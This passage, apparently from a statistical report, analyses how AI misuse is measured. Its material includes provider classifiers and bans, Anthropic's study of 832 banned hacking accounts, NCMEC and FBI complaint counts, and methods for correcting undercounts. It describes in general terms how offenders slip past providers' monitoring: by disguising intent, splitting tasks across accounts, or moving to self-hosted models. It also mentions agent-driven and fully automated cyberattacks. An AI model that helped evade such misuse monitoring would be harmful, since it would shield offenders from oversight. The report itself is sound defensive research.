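Providers first use classifiers, automated systems that check requests or conversations for signs of misuse. Some classifiers block a request immediately. Others alert investigators, who review the activity, look for linked accounts and judge what the user was trying to do. The provider may then ban the accounts and inform the authorities. Providers describe a few cases in public reports.

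Classifiers can't identify criminal accounts on their own because misuse is rare. Suppose criminals hold 1,000 of a provider's 1 million accounts, and a classifier flags 60% of the criminal accounts and 1% of the rest. It flags 10,590 accounts, but only 600 of them, about 6%, belong to criminals. Many of the false alarms would come from security researchers, who also write exploits and study malware. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 criminal accounts in the later stages, again with invented numbers.

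| Stage | Criminal accounts left | Which accounts drop out |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 1,000 | |
| Flagged | 600 | Those whose owners disguise their purpose or split a task between accounts |
| Investigated | 300 | Those that look less urgent |
| Banned | 240 | Those whose purpose remains unclear |
| Documented well enough to study | 80 | Those with little activity |
| Published as a case | 2 | Ordinary cases, and those too sensitive to publish |

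If a better classifier flagged 900 of the criminal accounts and the same share of flagged accounts were banned, bans would rise from 240 to 360 without any increase in crime. Stronger blocking could reduce bans, because a criminal who gives up after one refusal leaves little to investigate.

Investigations can also use evidence from outside the AI system. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines information from Gemini, Google's AI model, with Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake "expert community" with a website of copied academic work.

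The number of banned accounts can overstate or understate the number of offenders. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, of sending it almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). An offender may also have no account. Anthropic describes an attacker who stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use a model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Those requests would have appeared in the logs as a legitimate customer's.

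### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected these from a larger, undisclosed number because they had enough detail about what the users had done. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

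There are about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so each technique appears to have been counted once per account, no matter how often it was used. If so, a person who wrote one malicious program adds as much to the total as a person who wrote 500. The observations show what kinds of help attackers wanted but not how many attacks they attempted.

Most of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the accounts (67%) used AI to write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network). These percentages may partly depend on what Anthropic can detect. Malware is fairly easy to recognise, but the commands for moving around a network can look like a system administrator's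 normal work. If classifiers miss lateral movement more often than malware, the true share of attackers who use AI for lateral movement is higher than 6.5%.

Guru and colleagues created the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) to rank the accounts. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas, like the four-factor formula for expected harm, multiply their components instead.

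Whether the components are multiplied or added matters when one of them is zero. A criminal who has built working malware with an AI model but has no known victim might score 0.8 for threat profile, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying these scores gives a risk of zero. Adding them with equal weight gives 1.7 out of 3, or 57 out of 100, so the case still gets an investigator's attention before anyone deploys the malware.

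Because of this choice, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. An attack fails if any essential component is missing, but the other components can still add up to a high score. A score of 57 therefore doesn't mean a 57% chance of success, and an actor with a score of 60 won't necessarily do twice as much harm as one with 30. The score can even be high when there is no misuse, such as when a beginner with no harmful intent accidentally creates an exploit that can spread by itself.

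The study also casts doubt on two common ways of judging how dangerous an attacker is. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. A state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although several low-risk actors used more techniques than its 30. The group stood out for the software it had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This software let the agent carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help, a behaviour for which ATT&CK has no category.

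Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 actors who used AI for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But the scoring method gives extra weight to techniques such as lateral movement, which may explain some of the gap.

### Verizon's analysis of the same data

Verizon analysed 793 actors from Anthropic's data for March 2025 to February 2026. Guru and colleagues later extended that dataset by a month, so the two samples must overlap heavily. Verizon's median of 15 techniques per actor therefore does not independently confirm Anthropic's median of 16.

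Verizon also examined whether AI was helping attackers use unusual techniques. For each technique, its analysts counted the malicious programs and hacking tools that MITRE's catalogue lists as using it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concludes that AI has mostly helped attackers automate and expand methods that defenders already know how to detect.

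That conclusion fits the data, but the test could not have detected a completely new method, because every observation had to match an existing ATT&CK technique. Rarity is also a poor measure of harm. If AI enables thousands more people to use a common technique, they could do far more damage than one expert using a rare one.

Fewer than 1% of the 793 actors (at most seven) had a high or critical risk rating, so nearly all of those rated "medium or higher" must be medium. Verizon's description of the rating mentions how many times detection systems flagged the actor, the actor's technical skill and the platform used. These don't quite match the three components of ARiES, so the two ratings may differ somewhat.

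### Did attackers become more dangerous?

Guru and colleagues report that the share of actors with a medium or higher rating rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the next six. They take this as evidence that AI users are moving towards more dangerous activities, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. They also describe the number of attackers using AI as growing, which can't be established from a rising share.

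How much would detection or selection have to change to produce the whole increase? The calculation is easiest with odds, here the number of medium-or-higher actors for each low-risk actor:

**odds in the sample = true odds × (chance that a medium-or-higher actor enters the sample ÷ chance that a low-risk actor does)**

The odds in the sample rose from 0.50 (33.5 ÷ 66.5) to 1.28 (56.1 ÷ 43.9), or about 2.5-fold. If the true mix of attackers had not changed, the ratio in brackets would have had to rise by the same factor. The table shows one way this could happen, using an invented population that is identical in both periods.

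| | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-or-higher actors in the population | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number who enter the sample | 134 (13.4%) | 224 (22.4%) |
| Low-risk actors in the population | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Number who enter the sample | 266 (6.7%) | 176 (4.4%) |
| Medium-or-higher share of the sample | 33.5% | 56% |
| Ratio of the two chances | 2.0 | 5.1 |

An account enters the study only after it has been flagged, investigated and documented in enough detail. If more dangerous actors' chance of passing each of these three stages, relative to less dangerous ones, rose by 36%, the combined increase would be 2.5-fold. Such changes are plausible, though a 2.5-fold rise from a single improvement to a classifier would be surprising. The state-sponsored campaign came to light in the second half of the study, and Anthropic's investigators may then have looked harder for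 similar activity. People who attack live networks also tend to leave long records of commands and results, which makes their cases easier to document.

The increase could also come from how actors were rated rather than how they were selected. If the rating depends partly on how often detection systems flag an actor, adding detectors would raise the ratings of actors whose behaviour had not changed. Many actors may have been just below the medium threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would raise the share of actors at or above that threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%.

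There is some evidence of a real change in attackers' behaviour. Between the two halves, the use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes suggest that attackers were using AI at later stages of an attack, but they are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of medium-or-higher actors. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the most common techniques hardly changed.

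The mix of attackers probably became somewhat more dangerous, but the study can't establish by how much, so this evidence doesn't justify multiplying a harm estimate by 1.7. Anthropic could test the increase by applying the same classifiers and scoring rules to stored records from both periods, then rating a random sample of the flagged accounts from each.

### What published cases add

Case reports describe attackers' methods in more detail than a breach database can. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals stole login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, according to The Next Web, two people whom Anthropic describes as undergraduates in China ran groups of agents against roughly 50 organisations. SaferAI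 assumed that a ten-person ransomware group makes 200 attempts a year, and cases like these suggest that a much smaller group could now do the same. They don't show how many groups do, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases.

The reports usually describe damage in units that are hard to convert into money. In one case, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay. Anthropic didn't name the company or disclose whether it paid, so an outsider can't match the case to an insurance claim or estimate the loss.

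Some reported cases don't clearly count as misuse. Anthropic describes five in which scientists used its models for work that could support biological weapons, but does not assert that any of them intended harm. Anthropic's report also covers distillation, in which a company secretly copies the abilities of a rival's model. An estimate of fraud or hacking losses should leave out both kinds of case.

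Different companies may also report the same operation. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking spy had compromised the suppliers of hotel wifi networks to infect guests' devices. Microsoft had published a report on the same method of theft in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Adding up the two companies' cases would count one operation twice. But reading the reports together could connect the use of AI to what happened on victims' devices.

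OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers two influence campaigns and includes some evidence of their effects. One was a Russian operation in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). That rating applies to the campaign as a whole rather than to AI's contribution. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, but also to create fake leaked documents. Much of the published research came from local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

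The other campaign was Iranian and used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but that is its potential audience, not the number of people who read the articles. The campaign's social media comments attracted little attention. The first article that Antoniuk mentions appeared in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans. When operations last this long before anyone reports them, counts for recent months will be too low and will rise later, much like an insurer's count of recent claims.

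OpenAI also reports fraud. In August 2026 it banned accounts linked to a Cambodian operation that ran romance scams and fake investments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Estimating the harm from this misuse would require knowing how much the victims lost and how much they would have lost if the operation had not used ChatGPT.

The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes what Google believes is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system compared software before and after each security patch, worked out which flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and used it. Stolen data on one of the attackers'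 servers suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google also counted 22 zero-day flaws that attackers used in August 2026, up from a monthly average of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. The August figure is too high to be normal monthly variation, so it strengthens the case that attackers have sped up since the first half of the year. But it does not show how many of the flaws attackers found with AI. Published exploits remain a poor guide. After the developers of PHP, a widely used programming language, patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

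In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind analysed a much larger collection, more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks catalogued by Google's threat intelligence team. They used these to derive seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They then looked for bottlenecks, the steps that require so much time or skill from attackers that AI could make a large difference.

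The collection is useful for deciding which steps to test and which to include in a model of an attack. It doesn't show how often attempts occur, because 12,000 is the number that Google's analysts found and recorded, and the number they missed is unknown. The 12,000 also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 832, which is a number of accounts.

### Measuring use without reading every conversation

Anthropic's study doesn't include a denominator, such as the total number of users, and it doesn't report the share of misuse that its classifiers detect. Providers could measure both, but reading large numbers of private conversations would be intrusive.

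AI providers can study ordinary use by having a model read conversations and showing analysts only group-level results. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out details that could identify anyone. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts can then see what share of conversations concern topics such as web programming or job applications.

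In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that checked each one separately could easily have missed the pattern.

Clio is better at supplying denominators and revealing mass abuse than at counting the actors behind the rarest and most serious misuse. Its minimum group size hides small groups. If the minimum were 100 users, the 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement would not have appeared as a group of their own. A summary may also leave out the user's purpose. For example, "Asks how to test a login page for weaknesses" could describe a criminal or the website's owner.

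A provider can estimate its detection rate by having reviewers check a random sample of the conversations that its classifiers did not flag. Suppose a classifier flags 100,000 of 10 million conversations, and reviewers confirm misuse in 2,000 of them. They then read 50,000 of the other 9.9 million and find two more cases. At that rate, the classifier missed about 400 cases in total, which gives a detection rate of 83%. But with only two cases in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 98%. The estimate also assumes that reviewers recognise misuse, and they may not if a criminal has divided the work into harmless-looking pieces.

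Providers could also have testers create accounts and imitate known criminals, then count how many of these accounts the classifiers catch. This produces more cases at lower cost, but testers who copy last year's attacks will tend to make detection look better than it is. Using both methods would help, especially if the provider repeated them every quarter. The provider could then compare a rise in bans with any change in the detection rate.

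### Misuse that providers can't see

A provider's records cover only an offender's use of its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos it apparently planned to make with other companies' models. The February 2026 edition notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. One group can therefore appear in several companies' totals, even though each company knows about only part of what the group did.

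The largest gap in these reports is in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model receives no logs and can't ban anyone. The automated attack that Google reported relied partly on models that the hackers ran themselves. Anthropic found a consultant in Mali who had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

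John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, assumes in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every threat actor now uses AI in some way. If this is even roughly right, the published cases cover only a small part of AI-assisted crime, and the share of attackers who use AI is no longer much use for estimating the harm AI adds.

The gap can also make misuse appear to fall when it is rising. Suppose 1,000 people misuse AI in one year, all through commercial providers, and the providers ban 30% of them. The next year 1,300 people misuse AI, but 600 of them have switched to models on their own machines. The providers ban 30% of the remaining 700, so bans fall from 300 to 210 while the number of offenders rises by 30%. Better safeguards could make this more common by giving criminals a reason to switch. Evidence about criminals who switch has to come from their victims'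 networks or their own servers, as it did for the attack on the French websites.

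## Correcting complaint counts and incident databases for missing cases

Victims of scams or fake sexual images can report the harm even if the offender used an AI model that no company monitors. The main records of such harm to individuals are complaints to the police, reports to child-protection hotlines, and AI incident databases, which rely mostly on news stories. All of these sources miss many cases, and the share they miss can change from year to year.

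To enter a record, a case has to pass three filters. Somebody must notice it, somebody must report it, and whoever keeps the record must accept it and put it in the right category:

**recorded cases = true cases × probability of detection × probability of reporting × probability of inclusion**

Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the filter before it. In this invented example, the police count complaints about deepfake fraud.

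| Situation | True cases | Detection | Reporting | Inclusion | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 600 |
| Fraud increases by half | 15,000 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 900 |
| Victims get better at recognising deepfakes | 10,000 | 75% | 20% | 60% | 900 |
| A new form makes complaining easier | 10,000 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 900 |
| The police label AI cases more carefully | 10,000 | 50% | 20% | 90% | 900 |
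| Fraud doubles, but deepfakes become harder to spot | 20,000 | 25% | 20% | 60% | 600 |

Four of these changes raise the count by 50%, but only one of them involves more fraud. In the last row, fraud doubles and the count stays the same.

Real changes in reporting can be much larger. In 2023, online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. In 2025 they sent 105,877, more than 12 times as many. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase to a 2024 law that made such reports mandatory.

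To estimate the true number of cases, an analyst divides the count by the three probabilities. Small uncertainties in these probabilities can make the estimate much less certain. If detection in the first year could be from 40% to 60% and reporting from 10% to 30%, the 600 records could represent about 5,600 to 25,000 cases. The calculation also works only if every record describes a real and separate case.

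### NCMEC's 1.5 million AI-related reports

NCMEC's hotline, the CyberTipline, received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Only about 170,000 came from the public, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and online companies sent the rest. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, an apparent 22-fold increase from 2024 to 2025.

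Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which was checking its own training data. Before training a model, Amazon compares images and videos from the public web with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material, then removes and reports any matches. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said it had made 1,098,047 of these reports. Human reviewers later found that 99.6% of the matches were false, and Amazon retracted 1,093,671 reports and confirmed the other 4,376.

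Even the confirmed cases were not misuse of AI, because Amazon was looking for known material and said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images. They were counted in the AI total because NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox. Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for things as different as a newly generated image, a text request for one, and an old photograph in a training set.

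Amazon had set its matching threshold low to miss as little abuse material as possible. It scanned billions of items. If it scanned 2 billion, only about one in 1,800 produced a false match, but real abuse material was so rare that false matches outnumbered true ones by 250 to 1.

In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn recounts that 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, and that a press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading. The explanation for the misunderstanding came out only in January 2026, when Bloomberg investigated.

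NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the whole year.

| Type of report, 2025 | Number | Misuse of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,098,047 | No |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | Over 12,000 | No |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 | Yes |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file with a text prompt | Over 30,000 | Yes, though some attempts may have failed |
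| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | Over 145,000 | Yes, though the result is often unclear |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | Over 3,000 | Yes |
| Role of AI unclear | Over 133,000 | Unknown |

About 185,000 reports therefore describe misuse, or 12% of the headline figure of 1.5 million. If all the unclear reports also described misuse, the number would be about 318,000. Subtracting Amazon's reports from the headline figure leaves about 400,000, but the other categories add up to roughly 330,000, so the published breakdown does not account for about 70,000 reports.

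The categories may not be settled. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a senior NCMEC official said in January that other companies had made only "a handful of reports" about training data. NCMEC's March breakdown lists more than 12,000.

Removing Amazon's reports from only the 2025 count would understate the increase, because Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division also sent 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them were labeled as AI-related, other companies and the public sent about 36,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and about 400,000 in 2025. That is an 11-fold increase, half the increase in the uncorrected counts.

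Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. The later breakdown only partly supports this. Few reports, just over 7,000, involved users who generated or possessed such material, but many more involved users who uploaded abuse files to AI tools.

A few companies can determine the total, so misuse still may not have risen 11-fold. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sent over 135,000 reports in 2025, according to Fernández (2026), its head of government affairs for the Americas. OpenAI sent 75,027 in the first half of the year. If most of these had the AI label, the two companies account for more than half of the 400,000. Either could have raised the total by checking more of what its users upload.

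Following one company over time removes some of these problems. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, but OpenAI may also have gained users or improved its detection in that time.

### Fraud complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is the main US record of online fraud against individuals, and also takes complaints from businesses. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. For the first time, it includes an "AI Related" label, which applies to 22,364 complaints (2.2%) and $893 million in losses (4.3%). The label has no comparable figures for 2023 or 2024, so it can't yet show a trend. Even an increase in 2026 could just mean that more people thought to mention AI.

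The AI label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It could include a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading robot" run by a scammer who used no AI. It leaves out a victim who spent weeks talking to a chatbot and thought it was a person. The FBI believes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. Investment scam victims reported $8.6 billion in losses, of which $632 million came from complaints with the AI label.

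AI-related complaints have an average loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. This is not good evidence that AI makes scams more costly, because investment fraud, which has the largest total losses, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Excluding investment fraud, the averages are close, at about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints. The share of AI-related complaints that involve investment fraud is uncertain, because the FBI's table of these complaints by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364.

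Reported losses can be as incomplete as complaint counts. The FBI's IC3 received 3,611 ransomware complaints with total losses of $32 million, or about $9,000 each, while Coalition's average ransomware claim was $269,000. The IC3 figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside repairs, and some victims give no amount. It also excludes attacks that companies reported directly to an FBI field office.

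### Scaling up with a victim survey

A survey can ask people whether they were victims and, if so, whether they filed a complaint. Dividing the number of complaints by the share of victims who complained gives an estimate of the total number of victims. If 14% of victims complain and the police receive 1,400 complaints, there were about 10,000 victims.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 14% of financial fraud victims had reported to the authorities, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group. The federation's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's total losses for 2025 by about 7.1 (1 divided by 0.14) to get $148.2 billion. In July 2026 the federation also put losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which matches the FBI's $893 million multiplied by 7.1.

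The 14% is a share of victims, but the federation applies it to dollars. That works only if people with small losses are as likely to report as people with large ones. The table shows what can happen if they are not.

| | Small losses | Large losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Loss per victim | $500 | $50,000 | |
| Share who report | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| True losses | $450,000 | $5 million | $5.45 million |
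| Reported losses | $45,000 | $2.5 million | about $2.55 million |

Multiplying the reported losses by 7.1 gives $18 million, more than three times the true amount. Using a separate reporting rate for each group gives the right answer.

The estimate can also be too low, because a victim who went to the local police has reported to the authorities but may not appear in the FBI's IC3 data. If 14% of victims tell some authority but only 5% tell IC3, the correct multiplier for IC3 complaints is 20, not 7.1. The FBI's total also includes $3.0 billion from business email compromise, and a survey of individuals can't show how often companies report.

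The $6.3 billion estimate for AI could also be much too low or too high, because victims may not know whether the criminal used AI. The multiplier allows for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved, and it scales up any complaints that mention AI when the criminal didn't use it. A survey could not easily fix this, because victims can't report what they never noticed.

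Scaling is more defensible when the survey covers the same crimes, population and year as the complaints, asks about the same reporting channel, and gives separate rates for small and large losses. The survey also needs to include enough victims. If 500 victims answered and 14% of them had reported the crime, sampling error alone would give a range of about 11% to 17% for the true reporting rate, and 5.9 to 9.1 for the multiplier.

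A survey that meets all these conditions could estimate the total directly, though it would be open to the errors that Florêncio and Herley found in loss surveys. Combining it with complaints would help because complaints arrive every day. A survey every few years could estimate the reporting rate, and complaints could show which kinds of fraud had grown since the last survey, as long as the rate had not changed much.

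### Incident databases that rely on news

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, most of them news articles. Its editors decide whether each report describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The OECD's AI incidents monitor uses software to find and group news articles. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity of harm.

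These databases cover accidents as well as misuse, so anyone estimating harm from misuse has to separate the two. The number of victims also varies between incidents. A pupil who makes fake nude images of 30 classmates may be recorded as a single incident, and so may a scam with 10,000 victims.

For a database like this, the probability of reporting is largely the chance that a journalist writes about the case, which probably falls as that type of harm becomes more common. Journalists are more likely to write about a country's first deepfake fraud than its five-hundredth. Suppose newspapers cover 40% of 100 cases in one year and 4% of 1,000 cases the next. The database adds 40 incidents each year, although the harm has grown tenfold. A scandal can raise the probability of reporting by leading journalists to look for similar cases they would otherwise have ignored.

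Victim surveys can't easily supply the missing probability, because they don't usually ask whether a newspaper covered the crime. The databases are still useful for finding new kinds of misuse and checking whether a model has left any out, but their yearly totals should not be used as frequencies.

### Estimating missing cases from two lists

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists of the same kind of event to estimate the total number of events, including those on neither list. Suppose list A has 200 cases, list B has 150, and 30 cases are on both. List A contains 30 of list B's 150 cases, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all cases, the total is about 1,000. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

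The Chapman estimate is a version that works better with small numbers:

**estimated total = (cases on A + 1) × (cases on B + 1) ÷ (cases on both + 1) − 1**

In this example, the estimated total is 201 × 151 ÷ 31 − 1, or about 978 cases. The two lists together contain 320 different cases, so about 658 are on neither. Because only 30 cases are on both lists, the 95% range for the total is wide, from roughly 700 to 1,260.

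This range allows for chance but assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a case on list A is no more likely than any other to be on list B. News-based databases probably aren't independent, because a famous case is likely to appear in both. The next table has the same two lists, but with 50 well-known cases and 2,000 obscure ones.

| | Well-known | Obscure | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
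| True number | 50 | 2,000 | 2,050 |
| On list A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| On list B | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| On both | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Chapman estimate | 50 | 1,843 | 978 |

Two thirds of the shared cases are well known. They make the overlap large, so the lists look more complete than they are, and the estimate is less than half the true number. Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives about 1,893, which is much closer to the true number. Analysts would find it hard to sort real cases by how well known they are without using the lists themselves, but they could sort them by country, type of victim or size of loss.

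The underestimate is worst when one list is a source for the other. If all 150 cases on list B came from list A, the formula gives 200, the number of cases on list A, as if no case were missing. Comparing the MIT tracker with the AI Incident Database would give this result. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor are a better pair, but both depend on news reports, so the estimate would probably be a minimum.

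Complaint records can have the same problem when one organization refers cases to another. In 2025, the FBI's IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, and NCMEC received more than 80,000 reports. The FBI passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC. Anyone comparing the two sources would first have to remove the matches these referrals created, and then restrict both lists to children.

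Some errors make the estimate too high. If analysts recognise only 20 of the 30 shared cases, perhaps because the records leave out names, the estimate rises from 978 to about 1,444. Lists that draw on different sources, such as news in different languages, also overlap too little, which raises the estimate. False reports have a similar effect, because an invented case on one list will rarely be on the other. If 50 of list A's 200 cases never happened, removing them would lower the estimate to about 735.

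The method also misses cases that could not have reached either list. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that sent them in had labelled just over 11,000. If NCMEC published how many files both groups had labelled, researchers could estimate how many of the files it received were AI-generated. That estimate would still leave out images that offenders kept on their own computers.

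### Duplicates, delays and false reports

Before correcting for missing cases, an analyst should remove duplicates and records that don't describe a real case, because the correction multiplies these errors. At a reporting rate of 14%, each false complaint adds about seven nonexistent victims to the estimate.

Whether to count duplicates depends on what the estimate measures. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. An estimate of how much new material offenders make should count each file once. But sharing an image again may harm the child again, so an estimate of that harm should include the repeats.

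The number of reports can also exceed the number of offenders, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image and counts follow-up reports separately. In January 2026, xAI finished resubmitting its earlier reports with more complete information, covering 28,255 users. If these were the users behind the 135,000 reports from 2025, the reports averaged nearly five per user.

Companies can also change how they divide cases into reports. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, Discord plans to combine its reports into 12-hour batches. This should lower its total even if abuse stays the same. A technical fault at Meta, described in the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), matters much less because it produced only about 3,900 duplicates among nearly 11 million reports.

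The best way to measure false reports is to check a random sample. Checking 1,000 of Amazon's 1.1 million matches would have been enough. Reviewers would have found about four real cases and known within days that nearly all the matches were false. One company's error rate can't be applied to another, however. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies, and the complaints differ widely. TikTok, for example, routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation.

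Totals for recent months rise as late reports arrive. Insurers have the same problem with late claims, and their correction works here too as long as the delays stay the same. Old totals can also fall, as they did when Amazon retracted more than a million reports, so analysts should save a dated copy of the data they use.

Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them. NCMEC's count of AI-related reports could therefore fall by around a million in 2026 even if more people misuse AI.

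### When no correction is defensible

A correction needs evidence about the missing cases, and sometimes there is none. NCMEC has published no information on how AI was involved in 133,000 of its reports. Dividing them in the same proportions as the reports it could classify could mislead, because those may come from companies with different products and better records. A range of 185,000 to 318,000 reports therefore reflects the uncertainty better than any single number within it.

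A very small chance of a case being recorded is another reason not to correct a count. If a survey puts the reporting rate at 2%, give or take 1.5 percentage points, the multiplier could be anything from 29 to 200. The two-list method has a similar problem when very few cases appear on both lists. With lists of 200 and 150 cases, two shared cases give an estimate of about 10,100, one gives 15,200 and none gives 30,350, so a single matching error could change the estimate by thousands.

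In such cases the count can still serve as a minimum, provided it excludes false reports and duplicates. NCMEC has identified more than 275 children as victims of AI-generated abuse material. Nobody knows what share of all victims this is, so an estimate of the total has to come from expert judgement, with 275 as its lower limit.

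## Working out how much harm is due to AI

Even a complete count of frauds and break-ins would not show how many of them AI caused. Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes a claim that Coalition handled in 2026. An employee joined a video call with someone who used a deepfake to pose as the parent company's chief executive and asked for help with a confidential acquisition. The employee signed a fake non-disclosure agreement, checked the payment details with a law firm that did not exist, and sent $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong.

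The criminals certainly used AI in this fraud, and it probably made the fraud easier. It is much less clear that the company would have kept its money without deepfakes. Criminals impersonated executives by email and telephone long before deepfakes existed, and the fake law firm might have been convincing enough without the video.

Uplift is the harm that would not have happened without AI, but most published figures show only how often AI was present. IBM (2026), for example, reports that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", up 56% in a year, which implies about 16% the year before. Attackers might have carried out some of these breaches without AI, so the share due to AI could be lower than one in four.

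### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with smoking and heart disease, because some smokers would have become ill anyway. They use a formula that also works for AI:

**attributable fraction = p × (R − 1) ÷ R**

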